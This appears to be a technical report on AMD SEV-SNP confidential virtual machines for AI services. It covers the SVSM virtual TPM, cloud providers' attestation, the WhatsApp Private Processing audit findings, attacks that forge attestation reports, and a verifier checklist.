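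AMD's *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026), publication number 58019, defines how a guest's operating system communicates with an SVSM, so that any operating system can work with any SVSM that follows the specification. The current revision, 1.01, was published in March 2026, almost three years after revision 1.00. It defines five protocols: core functions, attestation, the virtual TPM, emulation of an interrupt controller, and a management mode for UEFI firmware. The last two are new in 1.01.

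Only the host can switch a processor from one privilege level to another, so every call to the SVSM goes through the party that the guest trusts least:

1. The guest's kernel puts the number of the call in a processor register, sets a flag in a page that it shares with the SVSM, and exits to the host.
2. The host is supposed to run the SVSM. The SVSM looks at the flag and does nothing if the host has started it without a request.
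3. The SVSM carries out the call, stores the result and clears the flag.
4. The kernel reads and clears the flag in a single step. If the flag was still set, the host never ran the SVSM.

Narayanan and colleagues write that the hypervisor can't suppress a message to the TPM without halting the whole guest. AMD is more cautious and warns that the guest cannot trust the host to have executed the call. The host can skip a call, but the kernel will detect this. A program that records an adapter should therefore load the file only after the extension has succeeded.

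The virtual TPM protocol has two calls. SVSM_VTPM_QUERY returns the commands that the TPM supports, and SVSM_VTPM_CMD passes a command to the TPM. The specification documents only one of these commands, TPM_SEND_COMMAND, which wraps an ordinary TPM 2.0 command such as an extension or a quote. Existing TPM programs therefore work unchanged once the kernel has a driver. Torvalds added a driver to Linux 6.16 in *Merge tag 'x86_sev_for_v6.16_rc1'*.

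The attestation protocol ties the TPM's keys to the hardware. The caller supplies a random number, and the SVSM requests a report from VMPL 0 with this value:

```
REPORT_DATA = SHA-512( random number | services manifest )
```

The SVSM compiles the services manifest, a list of its own services and their public keys. This list is unrelated to the manifest of weights and prompts. Each verifier can have a fresh report here, whereas the report in the 2023 design dated from boot. The SVSM erases the VMPL 0 communication key from the secrets page before it starts the operating system, so the operating system can't request such a report itself.

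A caller can ask for one service alone, and for the virtual TPM there are now two formats:

| Format | Content |
|---|---|
| Version 0 | The public endorsement key |
| Version 1, new in revision 1.01 | A version number, the number of keys, and the public storage root keys and attestation keys |

With version 0, the verifier still needs the exchange of secrets to link the signing key to the endorsement key. With version 1, AMD's signature covers the hash of the attestation keys themselves, so a verifier can check a quote directly. (The specification's list of attestation calls includes a third, SVSM_ATTEST_SINGLE_SERVICE_EXT, but it doesn't describe how that call works.)

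Neither format includes the registers' values, so AMD's hardware vouches for the key and the TPM vouches for the history. A user who checks the chat service on Friday would:

1. check AMD's signature, the debug bit and the launch digest, which now covers the SVSM as well as the firmware
2. compare HOST_DATA with the hash of Monday's manifest
3. check that the report's privilege level is 0, and recompute REPORT_DATA from their random number and the services manifest
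4. ask for a quote with a second random number and check it with the attestation key from the services manifest
5. recompute the registers from the log, and decide whether each entry is acceptable.

Adding an SVSM changes the launch digest but leaves HOST_DATA free, so an operator can commit to the starting state in HOST_DATA and use the virtual TPM to record what is loaded afterward.

### The state of COCONUT-SVSM

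COCONUT-SVSM is an open-source SVSM with a virtual TPM. Its developers aim to provide secure services and emulated devices to confidential guests. *SVSM vTPM* (Carvalho, Garzarella and Fanelli, 2024) reported that the TPM was recreated at every boot with random seeds, and that users could extend its registers from the guest with the standard `tpm2_pcrextend` command. The FOSDEM talk *Updates on Coconut SVSM* (2025) described the TPM as stateless but useful for measured boot.

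The developers also want a TPM that keeps its state across restarts. KVM Forum's *COCONUT SVSM* (2025) reported progress on this in September. The work involves encrypted storage that the SVSM unlocks after a remote verifier has checked the guest. A tracker task, Red Hat's *[SVSM] review upstream PR*, describes that storage as an important piece "towards a fully functional vTPM" and was still open in the available copy. A related task, Red Hat's *[SVSM] Package Coconut-svsm attestation proxy*, covers packaging the program that carries attestation messages out of the guest, and it was also open.

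The version of COCONUT-SVSM that Red Hat's engineers packaged in early 2026 was still a development release, 2026-01.devel. According to its installation guide, it needs a special build of the OVMF firmware, with the `TPM2_ENABLE` option, which the virtual TPM requires. Operators with their own hosts can use the virtual TPM to record boot measurements and log loaded models, but they shouldn't yet count on keys surviving a restart.

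COCONUT-SVSM's virtual TPM is now also available in preview on SEV-SNP machines in Google's public cloud, with the guest's operating system at VMPL 2, according to *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026). Kolga works at Google Cloud and Albers at Fr0ntierX. They use the TPM to protect the private key for encrypted connections. Normally that key is in the guest's memory, where an attacker can read it through a bug. An attacker who also saves a copy of the attestation evidence can then pose as the chat service from another machine. If the SVSM creates the key, the guest can request signatures but never sees the key. Kolga and Albers acknowledge that an attacker who controls the guest can still request signatures for as long as the control lasts.

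As of 2 September 2026, Google Cloud's release notes list no SVSM feature, so operators should ask Google about its status before planning around it. Without the preview, the guest kernel runs at the highest privilege level, VMPL0. The boot log in Red Hat's *Configuring a RHEL instance on Google Cloud with AMD SEV SNP* contains the line "SNP running at VMPL0", which customers can look for in their own boot logs.

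### Ordinary confidential virtual machines at Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Most customers rent a confidential virtual machine and don't control how the host starts it. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined what the three largest cloud companies offered, assuming that the customer trusts the hardware maker but nobody at the cloud company.

| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
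|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer chooses at launch | An image, ready-made or customised; Secure Boot; virtual TPM; integrity monitoring | An image, ready-made or imported; Secure Boot, with the customer's own signatures; virtual TPM | An image; Secure Boot; virtual TPM |
| What the launch digest covers | Google's firmware and the starting state of each virtual processor | Amazon's firmware | Microsoft's HCL and firmware |
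| Can the customer rebuild the measured code? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the guest get a fresh report with its own REPORT_DATA? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Where the virtual TPM runs | Under Google's management, probably outside the guest | Outside the guest | Inside the guest, in the HCL |

Secure Boot makes the firmware refuse boot software without an approved signature. Eisoldt and colleagues found no setting for HOST_DATA, custom firmware or an Identity Block on any of the three services. An operator on these services therefore can't commit to a manifest at launch by putting its hash in the measured boot image or in HOST_DATA.

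On Google's machines, the AMD Secure Processor measures the launch and the virtual TPM measures the bootloader, the kernel and the programs after it, according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* states that the TPM's measurements are "software-attested instead of hardware" and lists what each register holds. IMA uses register 10, and register 0 leaves out the firmware's code so that firmware updates don't disrupt verification. Customers who want to check the firmware need the launch digest and Google's endorsement of it, which Google Cloud also offers in a public storage bucket. Eisoldt and colleagues found no description of where the TPM runs and assumed that it was outside the guest. On Google's Intel TDX machines, the runtime register for the customer's own software is RTMR[3].

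Amazon's firmware is open source, so a customer can rebuild it and reproduce the launch digest. The digest doesn't cover the operating system, and Eisoldt and colleagues found that turning on Secure Boot didn't change it. Amazon processes each image with a closed-source tool before launch, and the customer can't export the result to see what changed. The hypervisor controls NitroTPM, Amazon's virtual TPM.

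Microsoft's arrangement is closest to the e-vTPM design. Microsoft's Hardware Compatibility Layer (HCL), a software layer that contains the TPM, runs inside the guest beneath the customer's operating system. At boot, the HCL requests a report with a hash in REPORT_DATA that covers the TPM's public signing key, and stores the report in the TPM. The host can't read the TPM's memory. But the HCL was closed source in 2025, so nobody outside Microsoft could connect the launch digest to code they had read. Microsoft was developing an open-source version, OpenHCL, but hadn't yet deployed it in its cloud service. The guest can't request a new report, so a verifier has to rely on the random number in the TPM's quote to show that the evidence is fresh.

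Every arrangement requires trust in AMD and in the guest software that decides what to record. The rest differs:

| Arrangement | What else the user must trust |
|---|---|
| A host that accepts the operator's own SVSM | The SVSM's code, which anyone can rebuild and compare with the launch digest |
| SVSM preview on Google's machines | The SVSM's code, and whoever supplies the expected launch digest |
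| Google's standard virtual TPM | Google's firmware and the systems that run the TPM |
| Amazon's NitroTPM | Amazon's hypervisor and its tool for processing images |
| Microsoft's virtual TPM | The HCL and Microsoft's firmware |
| REPORT_DATA alone, at Google or Amazon | The whole operating system, which the launch digest doesn't cover |

Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that these products are unnecessary under their strict assumption, because customers must still trust the cloud company with each of them. That conclusion is too harsh for many customers. A hospital and a drug company that pool their data may mainly want protection from each other, and Eisoldt and colleagues mention such cases, in which both sides regard the cloud company as neutral. But when an AI operator rents from Amazon and wants to prove to users which adapter is loaded, a NitroTPM quote is evidence only for users who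 trust Amazon.

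## Failures: unmeasured settings and forged reports

The systems described so far assume that the host can't change the guest's behaviour without changing the launch digest or HOST_DATA, and that a valid report always comes from an AMD Secure Processor that measured the guest correctly. Both assumptions have failed in practice. An audit of WhatsApp's AI service found settings that the host could change without affecting the report, and researchers have obtained false reports that carry valid AMD signatures.

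### The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, can't read them on its servers. But an AI feature that summarises a long chat needs readable text. Meta built a service for this called Private Processing, which runs the models in SEV-SNP guests. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the user's phone opens an encrypted connection to the guest and checks the guest's measurements against a ledger kept by a third party, the internet company Cloudflare.

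Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the service before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that six consultants spent 12 working weeks on it in February 2025. They had the source code and access to the deployed machines, and they assumed the attackers might be Meta employees with physical access to the servers. They didn't attempt physical attacks or review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware.

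The service uses three kinds of guest. The first receives the user's request, the second runs the language model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and the third checks the model's output. The phone verifies only the first guest, which then verifies the other two, so users depend on the first guest's software much as Contrast users depend on the Coordinator.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings: 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. Meta fixed 16 fully and 4 partly, and left 8 as they were. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) claims that Meta patched every vulnerability that compromised the privacy model, but the fix review counts two high-severity findings as only partly resolved, one about reproducible builds and the other about the identity of the processors.

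### Settings outside the launch digest

Two of the high-severity findings concern data that the host hands to the guest after the measurement.

The first is a disk of configuration files that the guest needs at boot, such as certificates and network settings. The guest used one of the files to set environment variables for a program that started with full privileges. Some environment variables make Linux load extra code into a program, so anyone who controlled the host could have run their own code in the guest and read users' messages. The disk isn't part of the initial memory, so the launch digest would have stayed the same.

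Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables. Their values can have at most 50 characters and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

In principle, a hash of the disk in HOST_DATA would have exposed the change. But some files, such as the one with the host's address, differ from machine to machine, so every server would have had its own HOST_DATA value and phones couldn't have known which to expect. An operator can instead put the settings that all machines share in one file, put its hash in HOST_DATA, and have the guest check the machine-specific values as strictly as Meta now does.

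The second finding concerns ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. They can contain small programs that the kernel runs as it boots and that can read and write memory. QEMU, which runs on the host, supplies the tables. Hess and colleagues confirmed on a test machine that a table from the host could write to the guest's memory without changing the launch digest.

AMD suggested using a virtual TPM in an SVSM, such as COCONUT-SVSM, to record the tables. Meta instead replaced the guest's firmware with one based on Project Oak's Stage0. The launch digest now covers the expected hash of the table, and the firmware compares the table it receives with that hash. An outsider therefore also needs the table to recompute the digest, and Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta publish it along with the QEMU command that generates it.

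Operators other than Meta can have this problem too, because QEMU's hash table for direct Linux boot has no entry for ACPI tables. An operator who builds on SNPGuard's workflow should find out how their firmware and kernel treat these tables before telling users that the digest covers everything that matters.

Users can't discover such gaps from a report, but operators can look for them. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, which means deliberately supplying wrong inputs. The operator can change each input the host supplies, one at a time, and start the guest. Either the launch digest or HOST_DATA should change, or the guest should refuse to continue. If neither happens, the guest has to treat that input as hostile.

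### Hashes of prompts and weights that users can't see

Meta commits to its model weights and prompts through Cloudflare's log rather than HOST_DATA. It sends their hashes to the log and gets back a signed proof that the log contains them. A guest program covered by the launch digest checks the proof at boot. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a separate assessment of the same service, also describes prompt hashes in the logs. Only reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can examine the prompts and weights themselves.

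At the time of the audit, the guest made the check, but the model server started even if the proof was invalid, and users had no way of noticing. The developers had declared that the server required the check, but their build tool didn't process that part of the configuration. Meta fixed this, and in a test the server no longer started after a failed check. Guests with GPUs also started without verifying NVIDIA's report, and Meta fixed that too. Both are cases of the missing checks described for the Llama example.

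The way Meta hashes a set of files has another weakness. The guest hashes the contents of each file, puts the hashes in alphabetical order of the file names, and hashes the result. The names themselves don't go into the hash. Hess and colleagues illustrate this with a directory of two prompts:

| | Original directory | Altered directory |
|---|---|---|
| First file | `summarize_long_conversations.json`, with the long prompt | `ignored.json`, with the long prompt |
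| Second file | `summarize_short_conversations.json`, with the short prompt | `summarize_long_conversations.json`, with the short prompt |
| Hash | SHA-256( hash of long prompt \| hash of short prompt ) | The same |

In the altered directory, the service would use the short prompt for long conversations, and the log would still contain the right hash. Hashing an archive that includes the file names fixes this. A manifest that lists each hash beside its file's role, like those in the earlier examples, also avoids the problem.

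The audit's summary lists this finding as resolved, but the later fix review lists it as unresolved. Meta replied that these files can't introduce unmeasured code and that its internal rules make the attack harder. This is a fair answer to the auditors' emphasis on malicious code, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which prompt the service used.

Reviewers also need to trace a launch digest to source code. At the time of the audit, someone at Meta compiled the guest's bootloader by hand, so one engineer could have changed it without a colleague's review. Meta now builds the binaries automatically from version-controlled code or checks them against recorded checksums, but outsiders still can't reproduce the whole image.

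Phones also accepted proofs of any age from any of Meta's logs, including test logs that nobody monitored. An engineer could therefore have brought back an old image with a known security hole. Phones now accept only proofs from logs on a fixed list, and the proof for a guest image expires after three weeks.

### False reports with valid signatures

In the WhatsApp findings, AMD's report was accurate about what it covered. BadRAM, an attack that academic researchers published in 2025, can make the report itself false. It makes two memory addresses refer to the same location, which defeats SEV-SNP's protection against a host that alters or replays a guest's memory. The host can then run a modified guest whose report shows the original guest's launch digest.

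BadRAM also makes HOST_DATA useless as evidence, although the attack doesn't need to change it. If the launch digest can belong to a different image from the one running, a matching HOST_DATA shows only that the host knows the manifest's hash, which is public.

AMD's advisory of December 2024 covered third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors. The attacker needs physical access or, on machines whose memory modules aren't locked against changes, control of the host's software. AMD responded with new firmware that checks for such overlapping addresses at boot. According to Asad and colleagues, a flag in the report's PLATFORM_INFO field shows that the check was completed. The check doesn't rule out a device that creates the overlap after boot, as the Battering RAM attack does.

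Extracting a signing key is worse, because the attacker no longer needs a guest. Each processor signs reports with a key it derives from secrets in the chip and from its firmware version. Someone with the key can write a report on an ordinary laptop, with any launch digest, HOST_DATA, REPORT_DATA and policy. Moving the manifest's hash from HOST_DATA to the boot image doesn't help, because the attacker also controls the launch digest. A virtual TPM doesn't help either, because the attacker can use a forged report to certify a fake TPM's key.

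Researchers have done this on the EPYC 7003 series, also called Milan, which was the first to support SEV-SNP. Hess and colleagues cite an inexpensive attack that requires physical access to the chip. They add that keys from compromised processors are freely available online and that AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips, valid for seven years. Asad and colleagues describe a newer attack by Shen and Qin (2026) that needs only software. It extracts the root secret from which a Milan chip derives its signing keys, so the attacker can produce reports for any firmware version. AMD patched the flaw that made the attack possible, but anyone who had already copied a chip's root secret still has it.

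A report also contains no date. If an operator keeps old reports to show which model it served last spring, and the processor's signing key leaks this autumn, nobody can tell from the reports alone whether they are old or newly forged. A log that recorded the reports as they arrived would show whether they existed before the leak.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker run their own code on the Secure Processor. It affects the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, and AMD had released server fixes in November and December 2025. AMD credits Muyan Shen, first author of the Milan paper, but doesn't mention that paper. This may be a different flaw from the one in the Milan paper, because AMD says exploiting it requires physical access, while the Milan attack needs only software.

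### Who has physical access

AMD says the attack in its August bulletin "falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model" because it requires physical access, and describes its fixes as an additional layer of defence. Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a company that rents a virtual machine from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers or a curious administrator, since a technician who tampers with a server takes a considerable risk and the provider has a reputation to lose.

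For an AI service, the exclusion leaves out the operator, whom users most want to check. Meta writes the software, owns the servers and employs the people who can open them. The same is true of any operator that runs a model on its own hardware and promises users that it can't read their prompts or swap the weights, and such an operator has the motive and the time to attack its own machines.

Locks on the data centre don't solve this by themselves. If phones accept a report from any AMD processor, someone at Meta can buy one, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate the service. Hess and colleagues rated this as a high-severity finding. They recommended that Meta:

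- use processors of the Genoa generation or later, for which nobody had published a comparable attack at the time
- keep the servers in sealed enclosures and have outsiders inspect them
- issue a certificate for each approved processor and publish these in a log, so that phones can reject all others.

Meta now registers its processors and publishes a hash of each one's AMD certificate in a Cloudflare log. Researchers can search that log for chips whose keys have leaked, but they can't tell whether somebody tampered with a chip before Meta registered it, so the auditors consider the finding only partly resolved. Meta plans to have hosts prove their identity cryptographically in a later design.

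### A verifier's list

Because of these failures, a verifier needs to make several checks besides comparing the launch digest and HOST_DATA with their expected values. It should reject a report if any check fails.

| What to check | Expected value | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | They lead to a stored copy of AMD's root key, and AMD has revoked none of them | A report that didn't come from an AMD key |
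| Processor identity in the certificate | A processor that the operator has registered | A report forged with the key of some other chip |
| Debug bit (bit 19 of the policy) | 0 | A host that decrypts the guest's memory with AMD's own debugging commands |
| Firmware version (REPORTED_TCB) | At least AMD's minimum for that processor series | Known flaws in the firmware |
| Alias-check flag in PLATFORM_INFO | 1 | Overlapping memory addresses at boot, as in BadRAM |
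| Mitigation vectors (report version 5) | The bits for all required fixes are set | A fix that the machine has installed but not activated |
| VMPL | The level at which the trusted software runs | Less trusted software in the guest that requests a report of its own |
| Launch digest | The digest of an image whose code the verifier trusts | Other software, including an image that skips the HOST_DATA check |
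| HOST_DATA | The hash of the manifest, policy or init-data | Another workload on the same image, whose reports would otherwise be interchangeable |
| REPORT_DATA | A hash that covers the verifier's random number and the guest's public key | An old report, or a report from a different guest |

Meta's phones originally failed the last check, because the guest's report didn't include a random number from the phone. Anyone who stole a guest's key could have kept using it with the same report. Meta now includes a random value from each connection.

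The firmware version appears in the report and also in the certificate that AMD issues for the signing key. The audit found that phones looked only at the report. Compromised firmware can write any version number there, but it can't alter AMD's certificate, so the verifier should check that the two agree. The verifier should also take the processor's identity from the certificate, because a forger can fill in the report's CHIP_ID field. Some cloud companies sign with another kind of AMD key, the VLEK, whose certificate doesn't identify the chip. Hess and colleagues advise against the VLEK for that reason and because a single compromised processor could leak it.

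There is no single minimum version for all processors. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a flaw that lets an administrator on the host undermine a guest's integrity. The bulletin doesn't list physical access as a requirement, so AMD's exclusion doesn't cover this one. It gives these values for the SEV-SNP component of the version:

| Processor series | Minimum | Additional check |
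|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 0x1D | Mitigation bit 4 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 0x1C | None |
| EPYC 9005 | 0x5 | None |

A verifier that applied the 9005 minimum to a 7003 processor would accept firmware with the flaw. The bulletin's text mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", which would mean the 9005 series, but its table lists fixes for the older series too. Enforcing all of the table's values is safer.

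The mitigation bits exist because a version number shows which firmware is installed, but not which fixes are active. The report has two vectors, one for the fixes active when the guest started and one for those active when the report was generated. A verifier should check both, because if the host turned on a fix after launch, the second vector shows it as active even though the guest may have been attacked before then. Reports older than version 5 lack these fields, so a verifier that needs them has to reject those reports.

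AMD's August bulletin refers verifiers to bit 5 of PLATFORM_INFO without explaining it, but AMD's firmware specification defines that bit as the alias-check flag. For the 7003 series, AMD notes that the update didn't change the bootloader's version number, so a verifier can't use that number to recognise the fix.

The VMPL a verifier should expect in a report depends on the design. Meta's phones expect level 1. A report used to attest an SVSM's virtual TPM should show level 0, and the verifier must also check the launch digest, as with the e-vTPM design.

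A strict verifier can also require other policy bits. Asad and colleagues suggest PAGE_SWAP_DISABLE, which stops the host from moving a guest's pages, and ciphertext hiding, which stops it from seeing the guest's memory even in encrypted form. Operators can't always comply. When the auditors asked Meta to enforce ciphertext hiding and several similar settings, Meta replied that its kernel didn't support them yet.

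The list needs regular updates. AMD published the April bulletin more than three months after the last of the server fixes and the August bulletin about eight months after, so a verifier that waits for bulletins leaves its users exposed. Trail of Bits notes that WhatsApp's minimum versions are in the app's source code. Meta has to release a new version of the app to raise them, and phones running an older version keep accepting the old firmware.
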